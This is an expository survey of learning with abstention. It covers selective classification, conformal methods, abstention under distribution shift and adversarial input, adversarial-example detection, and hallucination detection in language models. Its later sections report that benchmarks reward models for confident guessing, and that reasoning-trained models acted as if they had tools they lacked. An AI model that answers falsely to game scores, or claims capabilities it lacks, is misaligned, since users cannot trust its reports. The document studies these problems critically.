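El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that no rule guaranteed never to be wrong answers more inputs than the rule that answers only when all hypotheses consistent with the examples agree. If two consistent hypotheses disagree on a new input x, either could be the target. A rule that answers x would see the same examples and give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

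We can sometimes apply the rule without checking every hypothesis individually. A *linear classifier* in the plane puts all points on one side of a line in one class and the rest in the other. To check whether all consistent lines agree on x, we add x to the examples with the label "yes" and test whether some line still separates the two classes. Then we do the same with the label "no". If a separating line exists in both cases, the rule abstains.

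### A threshold and a single point

Let the inputs be numbers from 0 to 1, and let each hypothesis have a threshold θ, so that it returns 1 when x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. Let a be the largest example with label 0 and b the smallest with label 1. Every threshold above a and up to b is consistent. The rule therefore returns 0 up to a, returns 1 from b upwards, and abstains in between. (If one of the labels is missing, the gap extends to the end of the interval.)

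If m examples are drawn uniformly at random, the expected length of this gap is at most 2/(m + 1). To see why, suppose we draw one more input the same way. The rule abstains on it only if it is closer to the true threshold than every example on the same side. Among the m + 1 inputs, at most two are the closest on their side, and each of the m + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. So the rule abstains with probability at most 2/(m + 1), which also bounds the expected length. With 999 examples, the bound is 0.2%.

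The same probability bound holds for any other distribution, as long as we draw the examples and the new input from it independently. Coverage here is the probability that the rule answers a random input, so unlike coverage on the whole numbers, it doesn't depend on how we list the inputs.

A different class on the same interval contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each point a, the function that is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere. If all the examples have label 0, the all-zero function is consistent with them, and so is the single-point function for every a that is not among the examples. These two functions disagree at a, so the rule abstains on every input that is not among the examples. If the inputs are uniform, its coverage is 0 after any number of examples.

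Yet this class is easy to learn. We can guess 0 everywhere until we see the point with label 1. This guess is wrong on at most one input. If that input has probability p, the probability of a mistake on a new input after m examples is p(1 − p)^m, which is always below 1/(m + 1). For uniform inputs, p is 0 and the guess is almost surely right. The agreement rule abstains because the new input could still be the one exception.

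The usual measure of how many examples a class requires is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of labels. It is 1 for both classes, so it doesn't determine how often the agreement rule answers.

For a class of N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

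For a learner that always answers, the corresponding accuracy bound has ln N in place of N ln 2. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 5%, these bounds guarantee 99% accuracy after about 1,000 examples, but 99% coverage only after about 70,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener use single-point functions to show that the dependence on N is unavoidable, apart from constant factors.

Linear classifiers can be as bad as the single-point class. In a contrived example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the two classes lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The consistent lines agree on "yes" only inside the polygon whose corners are the "yes" examples. Any new point on the "yes" arc lies outside this polygon, so some consistent line separates it from the "yes" examples. The coverage is therefore 0 for any number of examples. But if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions,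 the rule's coverage tends to 1 as the number of examples grows.

### When the labels or the class are wrong

A single wrong label can break the guarantee without warning. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the examples are 0.2 with label 0, 0.9 with label 1, and 0.8 with the wrong label 0. The thresholds consistent with these examples lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the rule returns 0 at 0.6 without flagging it, although the correct answer is 1. A correctly labelled example at 0.7 would have exposed the problem, because no threshold would then fit all the examples.

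Choosing the wrong hypothesis class has the same effect. Suppose a protein level is dangerous only between 0.4 and 0.6, but we assume a single threshold. After the examples 0.1 with label 0 and 0.5 with label 1, every consistent threshold labels 0.9 as 1, but the correct label is 0.

Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop both assumptions and guarantee only that their learner does as well as the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. That hypothesis may still make mistakes. The exact method requires finding a hypothesis with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is often computationally hard, so they also develop a faster approximation without the guarantee.

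### Limiting errors on average

The oldest approach to abstention, from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, requires knowing the probability of each label given the input. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. If the most likely label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so *Chow's rule* is to answer when p ≥ 1 − c and abstain otherwise. With c = 1/17, this rule gives the threshold of 16/17 for the verdict "terminates" in the software-verification competition.

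Chow's rule has the lowest average loss of any rule, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. With c = 0.05, it labels a scan benign when the chance of that is 96%, and 4% of such answers are wrong. Its average loss is guaranteed to be the lowest only if it uses the true probabilities, and a learned model supplies estimates.

*Conformal prediction* doesn't need correct probabilities. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where we choose α. A common version works as follows:

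1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most q with probability at least 90%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model makes the sets larger.

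The 90% guarantee holds over all inputs together, not separately for those where the set contains a single label. A flag that answers only on those inputs and abstains on the rest can therefore be wrong on more than 10% of its answers. Suppose the possible labels are yes and no, the set is {yes, no} on 80% of inputs and a single label on the other 20%, and half of the single labels are wrong. The sets contain the correct label on 80% + 10% = 90% of inputs, as guaranteed, but half of the answers are wrong.

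*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the error among accepted answers directly. It looks for a confidence threshold t such that

P(wrong | confidence > t) ≤ α.

Raising the threshold doesn't always lower this error rate, because a model can be most confident on some of its mistakes. Earlier conformal methods relied on the error rate falling steadily as the threshold rises. The 2026 paper instead relies on the procedure that chooses the threshold being stable, meaning roughly that no single example affects the result much.

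| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rule | target in the class, correct labels | every answer is right |
| Chow's rule | known label probabilities | lowest average cost |
| Conformal prediction | new inputs resemble the examples | the set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α |
| Conformal threshold | the same, and a stable procedure | a bound on the error rate among accepted answers |

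All of these flags except the agreement rule can fail when the inputs change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested models that abstain when their confidence is low, including on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, the models fell further behind an ideal classifier that abstains on the hardest inputs first. Rescaling the confidence scores made them more accurate as probabilities but didn't close this gap, because rescaling hardly changes which inputs have the lowest scores.

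### Abstaining on arbitrary test inputs

The agreement rule stays correct on any input, but we have seen that it may answer nothing. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few mistakes in exchange for coverage. Their learner gets n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from another distribution Q, which can be anything. The target stays the same and lies in a known class. The learner has to keep two quantities small:

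- the probability that an input from Q gets a wrong answer,
- the probability that it abstains on an input from P.

They limit abstention on P rather than Q because abstaining on all of Q can be right, for example if every new scan shows a disease that was unknown when the examples were collected.

The learner needs to see the test inputs before it decides where to abstain. In the single-point class, suppose every training example is labeled 0 and the learner decides in advance to answer 0 on most inputs. An adversary who knows the target can then send the one exceptional point repeatedly, and if the learner answers there, every answer is wrong. A learner that sees the test inputs first can detect that one unfamiliar input keeps recurring.

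The algorithm, called Rejectron, starts with a consistent hypothesis h. It then searches the class for another hypothesis c that agrees with h on all the training examples but differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those the algorithm still accepts. If it finds one, it abstains wherever c and h differ, and searches again. When no such c is left, it answers h(x) on all remaining inputs.

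In the single-point class, with 1,000 test inputs and ε = 1%, Rejectron abstains only on unseen inputs that occur more than ten times. It answers 0 on the rest, whereas the agreement rule would abstain on all of them.

At most a share ε of the test inputs can get a wrong answer. If more did, the target f would itself be a suitable c, since it agrees with h on the training examples, and the search would have continued. Each round excludes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Abstentions on P are rare because the excluded region contains none of the n training inputs, and a region of limited complexity that n random inputs all miss is probably small.

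For a class of VC dimension 1, a failure probability of 5% and a million examples of each kind, the theorem guarantees at most about 2.2% errors on new inputs from Q and 1.1% abstentions on P. With 10,000 of each, the bounds are 19% and 9%. They shrink roughly like √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples of each kind, so halving them takes about four times as many examples. Without a shift, the error of an ordinary learner shrinks roughly like d/n, so halving it takes about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do much better than √(d/n) when there is a shift.

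Rejectron works on batches, and each search requires finding a hypothesis with the fewest errors, which can be infeasible even for linear classifiers. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if nothing is known about either distribution, accepting or rejecting the whole test set is no easier than judging each input, because an efficient algorithm for the first task yields one for the second. If the first algorithm rejects the test set, it has distinguished the training inputs from the test inputs, and the proof combines many such weak distinctions into a reliable one for single inputs. For linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a learning problem about logical formulas for which researchers have failed for decades to find an efficient algorithm.

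Klivans and colleagues also show that the problem becomes tractable if the learner can obtain the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. Suppose the correct class of x is the sign of w · x, where w and x are unit vectors. The learner can use these labels to find a vector v within a distance γ/3 of w. Then v · x and w · x differ by at most γ/3, so they have the same sign if |v · x| ≥ 2γ/3. The learner classifies those inputs, transforms the remaining data so that more of it lies far from the boundary, and repeats.

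Others have studied abstention under shift in related settings. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, as Chow did. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers systems that learn to act by copying an expert and abstain by stopping when their environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

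A system that must respond to each input immediately can't wait for a batch. In 2023, Surbhi Goel and colleagues introduced a model in which T inputs arrive in sequence. Some come from a fixed "clean" distribution, and an adversary inserts the others without telling the learner which is which. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. It is penalized for a mistake on any input, but for abstaining only when the input is clean.

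Learning a threshold shows why a learner must be able to abstain. An adversary can always send the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Either label is possible at that point, so a learner that always answers can be wrong every time.

If the clean inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the learner knows this, it can limit both its mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs. While the interval of possible thresholds is longer than 1/T, where T is the number of inputs, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the interval. Each mistake then at least halves the interval. Once its length is 1/T or less, the learner abstains on every input inside it. For a million inputs, this gives at most 20 mistakes, because 2^20 is just over a million. A clean input falls inside the final interval with probability at most one in a million, so the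 expected number of clean abstentions is at most one. The adversary can send any number of midpoints, but abstentions on them are not penalized.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every class of finite VC dimension d. When the clean distribution is known, the learner makes at most d · log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes over T inputs and at most two abstentions on clean inputs on average. For d = 1 and a million inputs, the bound is 48 mistakes.

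If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, it can't tell how often clean inputs will fall where it abstains, and the guarantees are much weaker. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. They prove that for some classes this can't be improved except by constant factors. With d = 1 and α = 1/2, a million inputs lead to about a thousand of each, up to a constant. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), from earlier the same year, had a bound of order T^(3/4) for both, which is about 32,000 for a million inputs before its extra factors are included.

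These results assume that the labels are correct and that the target function is in the hypothesis class. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, both the abstentions on clean inputs and the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis grow roughly like T^(2/3) over T rounds.

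### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many practical systems only try to flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. The learner is trained only on familiar inputs and must then separate them from unfamiliar ones. This differs from flagging errors, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one.

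*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no learner can detect out-of-distribution inputs for all pairs of distributions, because the two may overlap and the same input can then come from either. If overlap is ruled out, the problem is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Even then, when there is only one familiar class, the detectors must be able to represent almost every function on the inputs, as a lookup table can.

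Their positive results restrict what the learner may encounter. Suppose the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions. Then detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single hypothesis does nearly as well as possible both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it.

A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also helps. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the two are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of some training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region has a bounded size, we can say in advance how many examples are enough.

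A distance of τ is plausible between cat photographs and X-rays, but less so between images of two diseases that look alike. Without such a gap, an input near a training example may still be unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can then be impossible, even if the learner may decide when it has seen enough examples. This disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes possible again if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

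### Detecting adversarial examples

Many classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an adversary has changed slightly. Researchers have tried to build detectors that reject these inputs, hoping that this would be easier than classifying them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that any advantage detection has over classification is limited.

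Suppose a detector answers correctly on an original input x and, on every input within distance ε of x, either answers correctly or rejects. We can use it to build a classifier that is right on every input x′ within ε/2 of x:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it doesn't reject, and return its answer there.

The search always succeeds because x itself is close enough. Any input it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector's answer there is correct. Conversely, a classifier that is right within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that works within ε by rejecting an input whenever the classifier gives a different class to some other input within ε/2 of it.

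A good enough flag again yields correct answers, as in the flipping argument for yes/no questions, but here at half the distance. The search may take too long in practice, so the result doesn't rule out fast detectors for problems without fast classifiers. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing time, limits robust classifiers.

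He therefore uses the reduction to check whether published claims are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a detector with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data achieved about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

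Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare attackers and defenders with different amounts of computing power. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with moderate resources has at least one of the following:

- an attack of size about S that causes errors in every defender of size well below √S, while the defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones,
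- a defence of size about S such that, for every attacker of size well below √S, either most answers are right or the rate of flags differs noticeably from the rate on natural inputs.

The guarantees are modest. With one choice of parameters, the attack causes errors on 21% of inputs, and the defence guarantees only that either errors stay within 54% or the flag rate changes by 0.1 percentage points. Another choice lowers the 54% to 25%, but the change in the flag rate drops to 0.005 percentage points, and the attack causes errors on only 10% of inputs. A change in the flag rate also shows only that something is wrong with a batch, not which answers are wrong.

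The theorem doesn't extend to all tasks with many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can still withstand attacks on this task by doing extra computation after seeing the input.

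## Detecting false output from language models

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call *hallucinations*. People who argue about whether hallucinations are inevitable often conflate three claims: that a model which always answers must make some errors, that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, and that another program can detect a model's errors.

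An algorithm can flag every error of a model that makes infinitely many. For example, a model could store a finite list of questions with their correct answers, repeat the stored answer to any question on the list, and return an empty text for every other question. If every question has a non-empty correct answer, this model is wrong on every question outside the list, so it makes infinitely many errors. A program that checks whether a question is on the list is a two-sided flag for the model. If the model returned "I don't know" instead of the empty text, it would never be wrong. All this holds even if no algorithm can compute the correct answers.

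### Targets built to defeat a list of models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that models that always answer cannot avoid false output. Suppose an algorithm can produce a list of such models h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and number all possible questions s₀, s₁, s₂, … Let the correct answer f(s_i) be a text that differs from the answers of h₀, …, h_i to s_i. An algorithm can compute f by running those models and picking another text. Each h_j is then wrong on s_j and on every later question. More training doesn't help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

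This proof constructs the target from the models. For any computable f, some program answers every question correctly, and the proof doesn't exclude that program because it isn't on the list. The proof shows that each model fails on some target, but that target need not have anything to do with the questions people ask. The proof therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, which they base on their formal setting being part of the real world.

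*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and assumes that an algorithm can list all computable models. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that always answer. If one did, the function f, built to differ from every program on the list, would be computable, so it would be on the list and differ from itself. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the construction to models that output probabilities, and its proof also starts from a list of all models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mistake. It shows that there is a single target on which every computable model is wrong for infinitely many inputs, but doesn't claim that this target is computable. The target can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model with no errors.

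Whole classes of models must err on some natural targets. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all texts of length n in a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n of them, so a model whose running time is polynomial in n can't finish when n is large. These errors are easy to detect because the output is too short. Another of their examples is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no algorithm can do. A model that always answers this question therefore makes errors, and because the question is yes/no, the model has no two-sided flag.

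A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors in use. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the model with the stored list can have an arbitrarily low error probability for any target, given enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution as the users' questions. Their proof uses the fact that very long questions must be rare under any fixed distribution, so a long enough list covers almost everything people ask. But the list may have to be enormous, since 27 characters give about 2 · 10^14 texts of length 10. The theorem shows that the diagonal argument doesn't imply a high error rate, though it doesn't explain why models trained on a realistic amount of text make the errors they do.

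### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of false output. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to texts by predicting the next word in a large collection. The paper shows that a model trained this way will produce errors even if the collection contains none.

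Let V be a finite set of valid texts and E a finite set of plausible but false ones. We can use the model as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. To test this classifier, we toss a coin and show it either a text from the training distribution or a random member of E. If it is wrong with probability m, then the model itself produces false texts with probability at least

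2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

The classifier can accept a false text or reject a valid one. It accepts a false text only if the model produces that text with probability above 1/|E|. Each false text appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model produces the accepted ones at least twice as often as they appear in the test. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution, they contribute r/2 to m. The model gives rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each rejected text has probability at most 1/|E|, so false texts account for at least r − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the model's false output in the two cases gives the bound.

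The bound, read in the other direction, implies that a calibrated model with few errors can recognise most randomly chosen false texts, provided that false texts greatly outnumber valid ones. This doesn't give us a way to flag the model's own errors, because the false texts it produces most often are the ones it gives the highest probability, and the classifier accepts high-probability texts.

Birthdays show when m must be large. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, a model can't work it out from the rest of the data. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next example concerns a new fact. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model gives dates for unfamiliar people about as often as the training texts do, and 364 out of 365 of these guesses are wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the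 model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit version of this bound, which comes to about 18% for 100 million examples and perfect calibration.

A model that always returns "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts the training texts poorly. Later stages of training can make a model decline more often, but this worsens its calibration in the sense of δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

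This is compatible with the diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data is wrong for some target. This is true because examples alone don't determine the answer to a new question. To avoid errors while still answering questions, a model needs a reliable way to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

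### Judging a model from true statements alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a separate program can learn to detect hallucinations. They start from a list of sets L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each containing the statements that are true in one possible world. An adversary picks one of these sets, K, as the truth and a set G as the statements a language model can produce. The detector sees the members of K one by one, in an order the adversary chooses, and every member eventually appears. It can also check whether any statement is in G or in a given L_i. After each member of K, it guesses whether everything in G is true. It succeeds if all its guesses from some point on are correct, whatever the adversary chose.

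This resembles *identification in the limit*, which Gold introduced in 1967. The learner in that task sees the same examples but has to settle on K itself.

Identification can fail even when the list of possible truths is simple. Suppose the numbers 1, 2, 3, … stand for statements, and the possible truths are all finite sets of numbers and the set of all numbers. The adversary keeps showing the number 1 until the learner guesses {1}, which the learner must eventually do because {1} could be the truth. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the truth is the set of all numbers. But the learner guesses a finite set infinitely often and never settles on the right answer. If we remove the set of all numbers from the list, the task becomes easy, because the learner can always guess the set of examples it has seen.

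Dana Angluin found the exact condition in 1980. Each set L in the list needs a *tell-tale*, a finite subset T of L such that no set in the list contains T and is strictly smaller than L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the truth is a smaller set inside L. In our example, each finite set is its own tell-tale, but the set of all numbers has none, because every finite T is itself a smaller set in the list. (If the learner has to be an algorithm, some algorithm must also be able to list the members of each tell-tale.)

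Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for a list of sets if and only if identification is. We can detect hallucinations with an identifier by checking whether any of the first t statements belongs to G but not to the identifier's current guess for K. The verdict is correct once the guess is correct and t is large enough.

For the other direction, suppose we have a detector. At step t, we look at the first t sets in the list and discard those that don't contain all the examples seen so far. We then run the detector on each remaining set as if it were the output of a language model, and guess the first set that it passes. A set that lacks some member of K is discarded once that member appears, and a set that contains all of K plus other elements eventually fails the detector's test, while K passes both checks.

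Whether detection is possible depends on which sets are in the list. Detection works when the possible truths are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, although Karbasi and colleagues claim it is impossible in this case. The smallest number in the set of multiples of i is i, so the learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. In Angluin's terms, {i} is a tell-tale for the multiples of i.

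### Labels, single statements and waiting

In the second theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, the detector also receives false statements. The adversary now goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labeled "false" that belongs to G. If G contains a false statement, the detector eventually sees it with its label, so this method works for every list of sets.

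Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is weak because human labels cover only a few statements, whereas the detector is eventually given labels for every possible statement and so never has to generalise.

The impossibility result also applies only to a detector that must judge everything a model could produce. For a single statement, true examples are enough to reach the right verdict in the limit. We label the statement "false" until it appears among the examples, and "true" from then on. This works for any list of sets, including the list of all finite sets and the set of all numbers. A detector that must judge all of G fails on that list because, when G is the set of all numbers, it must get infinitely many statements right at once.

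None of these procedures gives a signal that a user could rely on at a given time. Suppose a model's only false statement is the billionth in the labelled list. The detector reports 999,999,999 times that the model doesn't hallucinate, and it is wrong each time. Only its reports of hallucination are final. The procedure for a single statement errs the other way, calling a true statement false until that statement appears. As with other verdicts that are right in the limit, the user can't know how long to wait for the right one.

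### What simple checks catch

Practical detectors use signals that are available immediately, such as whether a model gives the same answer twice. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood. Otherwise the model declined. We can work out from the published scores, approximately, how this check performs as a flag:

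| Model | Wrong answers caught | Right answers lost | Coverage with the check | Share of answers that are wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 70% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 56% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 51% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 54% | 45%, 37% |

For three of the models, the check caught about two thirds of the errors. The rest passed because the model made the same mistake twice or failed to detect that its answers differed. The check caught fewer of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, perhaps because this model had already declined to answer a third of the questions without the check and made its remaining errors consistently.

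A model's decision to decline a question is also a flag, and we can test it by telling the model to guess. Under the usual instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. When told that only correct answers would count, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. So by declining, it withheld about 73% of its potential errors and 27% of its potential right answers. If it declined at random, these two figures would be about equal. But it answered only 37% of the questions, and more than half of those answers were wrong.

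Newer models do much better on questions of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the firm's latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and the remaining 9% or so count as neither.

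Most of the recent improvement comes from greater knowledge. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that about 24% of its responses were wrong and 9% were neither right nor wrong. The newer model halved the share of wrong answers, while the share that were neither stayed at 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

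A model can reach a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly everything, so we need to know its coverage as well as the benchmark's separate hallucination rate. The lowest rate in the earlier results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Confidence scores need similar care. In mid-2025, most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had calibration errors above 70%, meaning their stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. But good calibration isn't enough to flag errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model hallucinates every time but has zero calibration error because it always reports 0% confidence.

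Other detectors use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Karbasi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for sentences labelled true or false. The classifier clearly outperformed methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Such a classifier, called a *probe*, is itself a learned approximator, so at best its accuracy is guaranteed on average for sentences like those in its training data.

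### When the questions change

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes two experiments in which training models to reason better made them worse at declining to answer. In one, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues compared two pairs of models on 20 datasets of questions, including unanswerable ones. One model in each pair had extra training in reasoning, which reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the training had covered.

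In the second, Chenlong Yin and colleagues asked models to do tasks that required a software tool they didn't have. Training on school mathematics problems made the models more likely to act as if they had the tool, even though the training involved no tools. This may be because rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to always give an answer. Training that discouraged this behaviour reduced it, but also made the models less useful.

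Small changes to a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. This suggests that a detector should compare answers to several versions of a question as well as repeated answers to one version, though the study did not test detectors. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so flagging every question about an image would catch many of them but would also flag many correct answers.

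### Paying for "I don't know"

Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fairly good response that contains false claims.

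The effect shows in the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. It ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, which was 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds t, which is Chow's rule again. This scoring is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, giving 0 for abstaining and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points.

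When the instructions offered half a point for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models in the table above scored below zero without the agreement check. They were still far too confident, since declining every question would have scored zero.

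The agreement check lowered plain accuracy for all four models when the question didn't state a scoring rule. When the question did state one, the check raised the score at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, and there the procedure picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. The gain at zero therefore came from a different method than the one that removed errors.

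*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, by Srijith Ravikumar, argues for changing the benchmarks. He points out that a random guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, while an abstention earns nothing. He wants benchmarks to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to rank models at a range of thresholds t instead of just one. A doctor and a novelist could then each use the ranking that reflects how much errors matter in their work. He also wants reports of how often models abstain on each type of question and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

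A model scores higher than one that always abstains exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds t. GPT-5 without the agreement check was right on about 53% of the SimpleQA questions it answered, so it does better than always abstaining at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.75.

Ravikumar cites the two experiments on reasoning training as evidence that language models need a better way to decline to answer, and he calls benchmark reform necessary. But he acknowledges that several companies have already improved abstention through training, without such reform. He also says he would change his mind if a training method brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention without new scoring rules. The case for reform is stronger as a point about incentives, because developers have less reason to adopt a method that removes errors if it also lowers the scores by which others judge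 their models.

Better scoring rules don't give a model information about which of its answers are wrong. If a model is equally confident in all its answers, the best it can do under any of these rules is to answer everything or nothing. The proposal is also limited to questions with short, definite answers. In a long report, a model may need to withhold one sentence and keep the rest, and Ravikumar leaves open how to score that.

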